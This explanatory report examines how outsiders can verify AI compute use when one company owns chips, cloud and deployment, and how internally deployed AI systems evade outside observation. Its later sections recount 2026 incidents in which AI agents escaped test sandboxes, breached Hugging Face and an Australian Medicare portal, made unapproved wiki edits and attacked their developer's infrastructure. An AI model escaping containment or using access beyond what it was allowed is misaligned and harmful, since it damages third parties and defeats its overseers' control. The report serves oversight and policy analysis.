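# Monitoring and verifying AI systems when one company controls the chips, the cloud and the deployment

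## The layers of an AI computing stack and the parties who run them

AI verification means checking, from outside an organisation, whether it has accurately reported which AI models it trained, how much computation they took, where it runs them and for whom. The checker may be a regulator, an auditor or a foreign government that has signed an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow agreed rules. It limits the task to operations that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, and deliberately excludes smaller users.

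Monitoring and verification are easier when several organisations run a system together. A chip company sells the processors, a cloud company houses them, a utility supplies the power and a developer trains the model, and each keeps records for its own purposes. To go undetected, a false statement by the developer would have to match all of those records. However, some companies now run most of these layers themselves. In a closed single-operator stack, one organisation controls the chips, the data centres, the cloud software and the AI deployment, and no independent party runs any layer. Outsiders then have only the organisation's own records and whatever they can measure without its help.

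### From the chip to the chat window

Each layer of the stack depends on the one beneath it, and each leaves a record as a by-product of ordinary business.

| Layer | Record | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Sales ledger, certificates for the chips' keys | Chip vendor |
| Firmware | Boot log | Whoever runs the machine |
| Servers and network | Traffic and utilisation logs | Data-centre or cloud company |
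| Data centre and power | Electricity bill | Utility and its customer |
| Cloud software | Job schedule, customer invoices | Cloud company |
| Model | Training logs, test results, the weights | Developer |
| Product | Chat logs | Developer, sometimes a reseller |

The bottom layer is the AI accelerator, a chip that does huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips are rivals. The vendor knows how many chips it shipped and to whom. Chips with the relevant security features carry a secret key fused into the silicon, and the vendor certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that without this certificate, a signature shows only that some key signed something.

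When a server powers on, it starts its software in a fixed order: permanent code in read-only memory, firmware (the low-level software that sets up memory and devices), a bootloader, the operating system kernel, and finally the application, such as the program that runs a language model. Cloud machines usually also run a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. In a measured boot, the hardware takes a fingerprint of each stage and adds it to a protected register, so a change in any stage changes the final value. The fingerprints record which software started, but not what the application did afterward.

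A server, or node, holds several accelerators, and a cluster links thousands of nodes. The links stay busy during a large training job because chips training the same model must keep exchanging results. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud providers already record, based on their privacy policies and six interviews. Providers routinely log power draw and traffic between nodes to keep the service running properly, and some also log how heavily each chip is used.

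The electricity bill is unusual because a company outside the computing business also has a copy. That outside record is becoming less dependable as data centres stop relying on utilities alone. *How AI is powered* (2026), published by the campaign group behind the Better Data Center Project, counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas generation dedicated to such data centres. A separate power company may own the plant and keep its own meter readings, but if the data-centre company owns the turbines, the only outside records are fuel invoices and emissions permits. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, uses gas turbines at Colossus, its data-centre complex around Memphis, Tennessee. One public count of those turbines comes from an opponent in court, the civil-rights organisation NAACP, which alleges that SpaceX unlawfully installed 57 of them at one site, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun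 Range*.

Cloud software decides which job runs on which machines and for how long, and bills for the time. Heim and colleagues judge this billing data highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter, which gives it much of its value as evidence. They also report that providers, by design, do not normally keep or inspect a customer's code and data. A cloud company can therefore know that a customer held 20,000 accelerators for two months without knowing what model the customer produced. This is partly the provider's choice, since a hypervisor in its standard setup can, as Gloria Z notes, read the memory of the virtual machines it manages. Unless the hardware encrypts that memory, the customer's privacy depends on the provider choosing not to read it.

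The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer holds this file, the training logs and the results of any tests. The product is the layer above the model, and it can be a chat window, a coding assistant, or an interface through which other companies' software sends requests. The developer also holds the product's chat logs, though users can keep their own side of the conversation.

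### Training, inference and who answers for them

Training adjusts a model's weights, and inference runs the finished model to produce outputs. Both use the same kinds of chip and are measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, revoked in 2025, asked developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak in the number format common in training. Musk said Colossus 1 had 150,000 H100s in a September 2026 post reproduced in Heffernan's *SpaceX*. At 40 per cent of peak, those chips would pass the reporting threshold in about nineteen days.

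The same chips could instead run a model that answers customers for those nineteen days. Heim and colleagues describe a cluster's speed multiplied by the time available as a compute budget, which its holder can use for one large training run, several small ones, or deployment. Knowing the size of the budget is not enough to determine how the holder used it.

Spending is no better a guide to how computing power is split between training and inference. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a prospectus in October 2026 ahead of a share offering. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, an article in Tom's Hardware, calculates from the prospectus that serving customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of the year. Training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66 per cent. Internal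 use includes inference, because staff run Claude for their own work, so these figures do not give the split between inference and training. Anthropic manages its computing power as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides that pool.

Three more terms recur in the literature. The operator is the organisation that runs the hardware and makes the claims being checked; Baker and colleagues call it the prover. The verifier is the outside party that checks those claims. A declaration is the operator's self-reported account of the work its machines did in a given period, for example that 4,000 listed chips spent March fine-tuning a particular model and used a given number of FLOP.

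*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses "data center operator" for whoever is responsible for the site and sets the institutional details aside. That is a reasonable simplification for a treaty between states. Within one country the details matter, because a developer that rents machines makes claims about work done on someone else's hardware, and the hardware owner's records can contradict those claims. When a company runs its work on its own hardware, there is no separate owner whose records could do this.

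### Three questions, four cases

How closed a stack is depends on who made the chip and holds its keys, who runs the building and the cloud software, and who can see the deployment. The stack is fully closed if the answer in each case is the organisation whose claims are in question. Anyone with an account can see the user-facing part of a public product, but the deployment also includes every copy of the model that the company uses internally, which account holders can't see.

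Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer that rents from several clouds. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its main suppliers and SpaceX as a newer one, with chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that the big suppliers, who are also competitors, may "gain insight" into how the business runs. This access is useful to a verifier because firms with no interest in flattering Anthropic hold records of how much computing it used and when. The same three companies also resell Claude, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so they handle part of its deployment too.

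No single supplier has the complete schedule of Anthropic's computing jobs, however, because it is in software that Anthropic wrote to spread work across the different clouds and chips. Anthropic has also begun to lease dedicated capacity under a programme named Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that outside partners will secure the land and power and manage the buildings. Anthropic would still have a landlord, but the landlord would probably know less about the jobs than a cloud company does.

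SpaceX runs its own data centres on chips it buys from Nvidia. It reported 1.7 gigawatts of "nameplate" computing capacity at the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Heffernan, explaining the company's filings, describes nameplate capacity as the number of installed GPUs multiplied by their power draw. The figure is therefore calculated from SpaceX's own chip count, not metered. Nvidia could check that count against its sales records, but those records would not show what the chips were being used for.

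The parties involved differ even within Colossus. SpaceX's prospectus says the company trains its own Grok 5 model there and leases capacity to outside customers (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Anthropic rents about 325,000 of the GPUs and keeps ownership of its models and data, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. SpaceX and Anthropic both have records for Anthropic's share of the machines, but for Grok there is only SpaceX, plus a chip vendor. Renting capacity in the complex does not let Anthropic see SpaceX's own work.

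Among the commercial cases, Google comes closest to controlling every layer. It designs the TPU, runs the buildings and the cloud software, and deploys its Gemini models in its own products. A certificate for a TPU's key would presumably lead back to Google, whereas one for an Nvidia chip leads back to Nvidia. But outside manufacturers fabricate the TPUs, so they know roughly how many exist. Other companies also use TPUs. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's commitment to Google at a minimum of $114.5 billion up to 2033, with a further $161.2 billion in rent for TPU equipment leased through the chip company Broadcom. Heffernan reports that Google has also agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026, and ServerNews names it among SpaceX's large customers.

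These gaps help a verifier less than their dollar value suggests. An outside customer may learn how fast a TPU runs and perhaps how much power it draws, which would help anyone testing Google's statements about its hardware, but the customer learns nothing about a Gemini training run in the next hall. For its own work, Google controls the chips, the cloud and the deployment. Other companies are moving the same way. Amazon showed its third generation of Trainium in December 2025, with a fourth in development, and Microsoft planned to rely more on its own chips, according to Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025).

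This description of a state or military system cut off from public networks is schematic, because armed forces don't publish investor disclosures as companies do. Few states can make leading AI chips, so most would buy them, and a foreign vendor or a middleman would have a record of the first sale. An outside verifier probably couldn't trace the chips after that. Government staff or a cleared contractor runs the building, and only cleared people use the model. The contractor may well be a familiar cloud company, since Heim and colleagues mention that large providers sometimes hold classified government data. Even if such a company is independent and keeps good records, secrecy law forbids it to share them with a foreign verifier. Baker and colleagues, who want methods that would work even against a state determined to hide a violation, include national intelligence services among their sources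 of evidence.

Closure is therefore a matter of degree, and it differs by layer, so ranking systems on a single scale from open to closed is misleading. The military system may be more open than Google on chips, because it had to buy them from an outside supplier, but on deployment it is more closed than any company with a public product. The degree of closure can also vary between buildings or change when a lease ends.

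### What "closed" does not mean here

A model is usually called closed when its developer does not release the weights, but this is separate from whether outsiders can observe the developer's data centres. Meta released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, and Heim and colleagues name Meta as a company that provides its computing power mostly to itself. Someone who downloads a Llama model can test it for as long as they like, but they can't learn from it how many copies Meta runs internally or what other models its data centres are training. Anthropic, by contrast, does not release its weights but has many suppliers who can count its machines.

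A developer may have good commercial reasons to hide its training methods and good security reasons to guard its weights, but it can do both without hiding how much computation it runs. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference, and estimate the computation either one used, from billing and technical data that reveal no code. Published research is no substitute for this information, because readers of even a full and honest paper about one training run will not know what the same chips did in the month after it ended.

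## What outsiders lose when one company holds every layer

A government that wants to know how much computation went into an AI model can ask the developer or the cloud company that rents machines to the developer. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks already check their customers on a government's behalf. A developer that owns its machines has no such intermediary, and the proposal leaves that case largely unsolved.

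### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Under the proposal, cloud providers would protect models and data from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify some of what customers claim, and cut off customers who break the rules. The scheme would apply only to the few companies that rent enough computing to train or deploy a leading model.

Verification starts with the cloud provider checking the customer's identity. The provider then estimates how much of the compute budget the customer used, a step Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. It can also try to tell training from inference by how the chips behave. A large training run usually keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, produces regular patterns of traffic between them and exchanges little data with the internet.

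Software can detect such patterns, at least in the laboratory. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, built on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. They doubt that the classifiers would work as well in a commercial data centre, because researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves on a few hardware set-ups. A 5 per cent error rate may also be too high when a false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The provider cannot learn finer details, such as which data a customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test, without reading the customer's code or data.

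Providers would hold most records until a regulator with legal authority asked for them, but would report any violation they had reasonable grounds to suspect without being asked. A government could also require them to report every very large training run.

Egan and Heim (2023) had already worked out the identity checks in more detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. "Know your customer" rules require banks to establish who their clients are and report suspicious ones. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the duty would begin when a customer's total computation reached a set threshold, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4, with warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of it. The provider would collect the company's registration details, the names of its directors and the people who ultimately own or control it, and a general statement of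 what the computing is for. It would also watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose, and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Signs of high risk could include unclear funding or a place on the Entity List, the US register of companies under export restrictions.

A company that trains on its own machines has no customer to identify. Egan and Heim say only that their scheme is "open to the possibility" of covering in-house computing. They suggest large technology companies could keep the same records about themselves, but expect the government would probably need new legal authority to require this. Heim and colleagues argue more firmly that a company should not escape the rules by labelling its computing as internal. But they concede that verification and enforcement are weaker when the developer and provider are the same firm, and that whistleblower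 schemes, closer financial-style supervision or direct inspections may be needed. Each of these brings in a new outsider to do what an independent cloud company would have done.

### What became of the US rules

Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since revoked, covered companies with their own data centres. It required developers to report on training runs, and owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' location and total computing power. The threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. But Heim and colleagues point out that the order did not specify how anyone would check the developers' reports. A developer with its own cluster would have filed both reports itself.

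The order's duties on cloud companies covered only foreign customers. To carry them out, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have to report any deal they knew could lead to a foreign person training a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included wilful blindness. The proposal rested on two executive orders, one of which, Executive Order 14110, has been revoked. The AI policy database AGORA still lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy of the text from March 2025.

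A customer check did become law in November 2026, but for a different purpose. The Bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new rule a significant departure from that advice. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. That is equivalent to about 750 H100s. Suppliers must also ask whether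 a foreign data centre has customers from the restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The Bureau's legal authority over remote access is uncertain. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this power explicitly, and Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that without such a law the Bureau had no authority to require a licence. The House passed the bill in January 2026 (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), and it was still moving through Congress in July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026).

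Even if the rule survives, it does little about closed stacks. It requires a licence only when the computing is for certain kinds of customer, so it does not cover an American developer training its own model in its own American data centre. Other laws now require some developers to report directly to governments, but those reports are again the developer's own account.

### One training run, rented and owned

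Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government of any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A developer declares that it trained a model on 20,000 H100s for sixty days. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that is about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under the limit. A former employee then says the run used 50,000 chips. In the same sixty days, that many chips would perform just over 10²⁶ operations, and the developer would have broken the law.

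If the developer rented the machines, the regulator can ask the cloud company for its invoices. A declared run of 20,000 chips for sixty days would use about 29 million chip-hours, while 50,000 chips would use 72 million. If the invoices show 72 million, the developer may reply that the other 30,000 chips were serving customers. The cloud company's network logs can help test this, because a single run across 50,000 chips would produce heavy traffic among all of them, whereas a service for customers would exchange more data with the internet. To support a false declaration, the cloud company would have to falsify its own accounts, which would carry some risk and perhaps bring it little gain.

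Now suppose the developer owns the machines, so there is no invoice. The regulator can still ask for the job schedule, the network logs, the power logs and records of how busy each chip was, and all four may indicate that 20,000 chips were in use. But the company that made the declaration also runs the systems that produced them. The electricity bill may show that the site drew enough power for 50,000 busy chips, but a monthly total doesn't show what the extra 30,000 were doing, which is the point in dispute.

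People have more reason to trust records when parties with separate interests made them. When one company controls the chips, the cloud and the deployment, it makes all the records itself, so agreement among them proves less.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose three outside firms each hold a record of the run, and each record has a 1-in-10 chance of matching a false declaration, through error or dishonesty. If the firms act independently, the chance that all three match is 1 in 1,000, so a regulator who finds three matching records has strong evidence that the declaration is true. If the developer wrote all three records and intended to deceive, they would almost certainly match, and the regulator would learn almost nothing from comparing them.

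### How well the argument holds

The first premise is sound, but separate companies do not always have separate interests. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when a developer has close financial ties to its cloud provider, since both profit from rapid progress. Their examples are Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Amazon's to Anthropic, and they note that the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024. Even a small chance of collusion limits how much matching records can prove. If there is a 1-in-50 chance that all three firms in the example have agreed on a false story, a false declaration has at least a 1-in-50 chance of being backed by three matching records, however many more documents the firms supply. Heim and colleagues suggest rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers,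 and antitrust limits on the closest partnerships.

An independent provider may also know very little. Egan and Heim note that some cloud companies sell "confidential" computing, which is designed to prevent the provider from seeing the customer's data. Such a provider may have little more than billing records. A regulator shouldn't assume that a rented system is well monitored just because two companies are involved.

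Even when one company holds every layer, utilities, chip foundries and customers keep some of their own records. Financial auditors can also see what the company spent on hardware, although the company pays them and they check its accounts, not its training runs. Together, these outsiders can work out the most computing the company could have done, but they can't tell a regulator what a particular group of chips did on a particular day.

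The engineers who ran the disputed job know how large it was, and faking consistent logs for tens of thousands of chips over two months would probably require help or silence from several of them. Egan and Heim therefore suggest rewarding employees who report violations, as US law does for money laundering. But employees depend on the company for their income, and many know only their own part of a project. In the example, a former employee's word started the dispute, but without documents it probably wouldn't settle it. These objections narrow the premise, but it remains true that the operator makes nearly all the detailed records of what its chips did.

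Records from a single company do little to rule out a deliberate lie, but they can still expose a mistake. If the job schedule shows 20,000 chips and the network logs show 50,000, the company needs to explain the difference, even if it wrote both records. Large companies do make such mistakes, and a dishonest one may forget to alter a record.

A single operator may have better records than a chain of suppliers. Heim and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to spot a training run spread across one provider's data centres, because that provider can see all of them. When a customer divides its work among several providers, none of them can see all of it. They would have to share information about their clients, which antitrust law may restrict.

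The in-house operator also has the code, the training data and the training logs, which a cloud company normally doesn't inspect. An inspector with full access could compare the training log with chip activity, hour by hour, and would deal with only one company. With rented machines, the inspector would need access to both the developer and its suppliers, and each might cite its duty of confidentiality to the other.

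How much a verifier loses when one company holds every layer therefore depends on access. Outsiders who can't demand records are in the worst position, because they have no second company to ask. An inspector with full access could be better off than with a rented system, but only if they can check the logs against a measurement the operator doesn't control. Otherwise the inspector sees more detail but still has to trust the operator.

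### Why companies close their stacks

Companies run their own systems for many reasons unrelated to avoiding regulators. For example, a company that uses enormous amounts of computing may save money by owning the machines, since it no longer pays a cloud provider's profit margin.

A model's weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and every supplier with access to the machines is a possible route for a thief. Heim and colleagues think that a careful customer and a careful cloud provider can together stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. A developer worried about such hackers therefore has good reason to limit how many outsiders have access, including inspectors.

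Privacy law restricts what a company may do with its users' conversations, and users may worry about governments as much as about companies. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used surveillance orders to get access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and even technical logs that contain no code can reveal them. For example, the traffic between chips may show how a developer divides a model among them, which affects the speed and cost of training.

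A company hiding a training run would give the same reasons, and they would be just as true. If the regulator in the example asks for the network logs, the developer can refuse because the logs would expose its training methods, which is true whether the run used 20,000 chips or 50,000. Nearly every large developer has weights and methods to protect, so honest companies will often refuse too, and a refusal alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

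That reason to refuse would not apply to a request for only the total number of chip-hours. The developer may still refuse because it fears a rival could work out its plans from the total, or because its lawyers advise it to volunteer nothing.

Katten explains that the new export rule presumes a supplier knows of a prohibited use if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, which gives the supplier a strong reason not to sell. A similar presumption for developers that own their machines would put pressure both on companies that are hiding something and on those that are only protecting their weights. Heim and colleagues call for research into tools that would avoid this problem, such as cryptographic proofs that show how much computing a company used and reveal nothing else. If such proofs were practical, a company could answer the regulator without revealing its secrets,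 and it would be much harder to give an innocent explanation for refusing.

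## AI systems used only inside the company, and the 2026 incidents that exposed some of them

Some of the computing that outsiders can't see runs AI models that have no outside users. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers' intentions.

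A company's staff may use an internal AI system to write code, run experiments or analyse customer data. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this use from development, when the system is not yet doing useful work. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a company may use a research model while still training and testing it. The difference is small for an outside observer, since in both cases only the company can see or use the model.

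### Why a release leaves more evidence

A released model has a name, a launch date and an interface that outsiders can test. Kwon and Casper list the information that a release generates: user reports, analysis by researchers, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. All of this requires little help from the developer. Only employees use an internal system, and they usually owe the company confidentiality.

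Outsiders also have no fixed version of an internal model to ask about. Developers try to keep each version of a released model stable because customers build software on it and complain when its behaviour changes. Staff can keep retraining an internal model on new data, connect it to other systems or split it into several variants, so a test result from March may not describe the model running in April. Kwon and Casper point out that this kind of development has no natural checkpoints at which to assess the system.

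Tests of the public product are also a poor guide to the systems a company runs internally. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them do things that customers' versions never can, such as change the company's code or start training runs. After the July breach described below, OpenAI measured how readily its models compromised the surrounding computer systems during a hacking test. They could be more than a hundred times less likely to do so when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. A researcher who could test only ChatGPT would probably have missed most of this behaviour.

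### Why the most capable systems may stay inside

Every model is internal at first, because the developer has to train and test it before selling it. Stix and colleagues predict that companies will use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems are in service.

Stix and colleagues expect AI companies to cut back on what they offer outsiders as they race to automate their own research. They argue that researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has, so a model that can do part of their work helps the company build a better model sooner. The better model can do more of the work, and the company in front pulls further ahead. Selling the model would show rivals how far the company had got and let them use it too.

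But the need for revenue gives companies a reason to release their best models. A company can pay computing bills as large as Anthropic's only from sales or from investors who expect sales. If it holds back its best model while a rival sells a similar one, customers will go to the rival. Customers also find faults and uses that a few thousand employees would miss.

A purely commercial developer would keep a model to itself only if the model's work was worth more to the developer's research than to its customers, because chips that serve customers can't run the company's own experiments at the same time. That could happen with a model that greatly speeds up AI research. So far, heavy internal use and public sale have gone together. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to another ITPro report that OpenAI researchers use around $600 worth of AI output a day, and some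 use more than $7,000.

A company can also keep a model internal because of safety concerns. ITPro reports that OpenAI won't release its next Astra model for this reason. Withholding a model protects the public from its misuse, but the company still has the weights, and outsiders can't examine the model through a public interface.

OpenAI's July breach revealed a model that partly fits Apollo's prediction. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model" more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. A week later, OpenAI described it as an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying only a small number of staff used it. Because the model was a research tool, it is weak evidence that companies hold back products to gain an advantage. But outsiders learned about it because of an accident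 and could not check either description.

### Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own monitoring had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. The company then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. The logs showed that AI agents, programs in which a model takes many actions on its own, had carried out the attack, but not which model the agents used or who was running them.

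The agents were OpenAI's and had escaped, during a test of hacking ability, from an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate activity inside its own network, but it did not yet connect that activity with the breach.

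OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI had found material from Hugging Face among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face recognised two of the items from its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its logs. Neither company could have made the connection as quickly alone. The match was strong evidence because neither had written the other's records.

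OpenAI ran part of its research environment on a public cloud, so its stack was not fully closed. Even so, the victim, not the cloud company, was the first outsider to raise the alarm.

It is harder to say when OpenAI knew. According to its technical report, an internal team saw agents with forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a related test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised system offline, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how the agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI concedes that some of these early warnings could have led to a faster response.

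A verifier who asked OpenAI on 6 July whether it had lost control of any agents might therefore have received a sincere but wrong answer. The logs already contained evidence of a loss of control, but the people likely to sign the answer did not understand its significance.

### A breach that Australia did not notice

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching health statistics gained unauthorised access to a portal run by the government agency Services Australia. The portal publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records.

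OpenAI found the access itself, in a review of past model activity that it began after the Hugging Face breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites documents tabled in parliament showing that OpenAI had an internal record of the event by 12 August. The company emailed the Australian government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the email went to "just the public mailbox", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). He announced the breach in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia), according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

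The announcement came 97 days after the event. OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the access in its own records and another 29 to tell the government, which took 13 more to tell the public. A rule requiring a company to report within, say, three days of discovery would have shortened only the 29-day delay.

The table compares these two cases with a pair of tests that outside organisations ran on OpenAI's models.

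| Case | Date of event | First to notice | OpenAI knew | Affected party knew | Public knew | Days from event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Week of 13 July | 16 July (breach); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 5 (breach); 10 (OpenAI's role) |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | 97 |
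| UK AI Security Institute test | 25–28 July | The institute | 3 August | No date given | By 4 August | At most 10 |
| Irregular test | No date given | Irregular | 29 July | No date given | 4 August | Unknown; 6 after OpenAI knew |

For Hugging Face, the table counts from 11 July, the approximate date of detection, and gives the day OpenAI linked its agents to the breach. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, in Tom's Hardware, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would put detection at about 11 July, slightly earlier than Hugging Face's own notice suggests.

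### Tests run by someone else

The last two rows come from OpenAI's statement of 4 August (OpenAI, 2026), which described incidents at two outside testers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, began a test of models' hacking skills on 25 July. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It identified 19 events in which models had exceeded the test's limits. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models.

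Irregular, a security-testing company, told OpenAI on 29 July that a model had attacked a real website. The website's address happened to match the name of an invented target, and the model seems to have taken it for part of the exercise.

In both tests, an outside tester was monitoring OpenAI's models and told the company what they had done. The institute took six days to inform OpenAI after detecting the activity, so an outside organisation may also be slow to report an incident. But OpenAI could not have kept either incident secret. When a developer runs the same kind of test on its own machines, it may be the only organisation that knows what happened.

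Irregular also reported related incidents involving other developers' models. ITPro lists Meta and Anthropic among the companies affected by faulty settings in Irregular's tests. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models was internal. The earliest breach became public at least 91 days after it happened.

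### How far victims' logs can reach

Of the organisations affected in these cases, only Hugging Face is known to have caught the agents through its own routine monitoring. The review that OpenAI started after that breach uncovered the Medicare case. As the review widened, OpenAI notified dozens of third parties by 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, and more than 100 organisations by early October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026).

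The news also prompted organisations to search their own records. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, looked for signs of AI agents on its sites and published its findings on 5 October. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) describes unapproved edits and heavy automated traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The edits were on pages that ordinary readers could not see. If the agents did contribute to the outage, the public did not learn of it for at least 127 days.

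Press reports seem to have played a smaller part. One possible example is an incident on a German wiki. According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*), OpenAI confirmed the incident in early September. The word "confirmed" suggests that someone else had raised it first.

A victim's logs have an advantage over most evidence about internal systems because the AI company doesn't write them and normally can't edit them. They also record when things happened, so a verifier can use them to check the company's later account. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face eventually recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. If OpenAI had given the wrong dates for the attack, Hugging Face could have used those records to contradict it.

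But the quality of the logs depends on how well the victim monitors its systems. Hugging Face, an AI company, uses language models to sort its security alerts. The Medicare portal was an old system due for replacement, and Raj reports in *OpenAI agent breached Australian govt website in July* that an inquiry will examine why Australia's security agencies missed the breach. Many websites probably have weaker protection than either. Organisations also routinely delete old records to save space, so even a good log may be gone before anyone thinks to search it.

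Agents that behave like ordinary visitors are even harder to find. The agent that entered the Medicare portal, or others doing the same research, also visited three other Australian health and crime-statistics sites. Those visits broke no rules, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the activity resembled that of a member of the public. OpenAI's technical report also describes agents creating content on Hugging Face without authorisation in May, two months before the breach. Hugging Face's July notice doesn't mention this.

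Logs from the receiving end also contain little information about the sender. Hugging Face needed OpenAI's records to identify the model, and Wikimedia said only that it "believes" OpenAI ran the agents. Regulators could require developers to disclose, at least in confidence, the network addresses their research systems use. Website owners could then check their logs against the list. The check would miss traffic that arrived through someone else's service or from addresses the developer left off the list.

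### Incidents that nobody outside could notice

Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment generates no external signals. This holds for agents that stay on the company's own network, but the 2026 incidents showed that an internal agent with internet access can leave traces on other people's systems. OpenAI's report includes several attacks by its agents on its own infrastructure. The public knows about these attacks because OpenAI chose to describe them, and outsiders have no logs with which to confirm or complete its account.

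California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the safety of its testing and called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK reported that the complaint alleges OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but had told investigators about more than 80. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public had heard about roughly a third of them.

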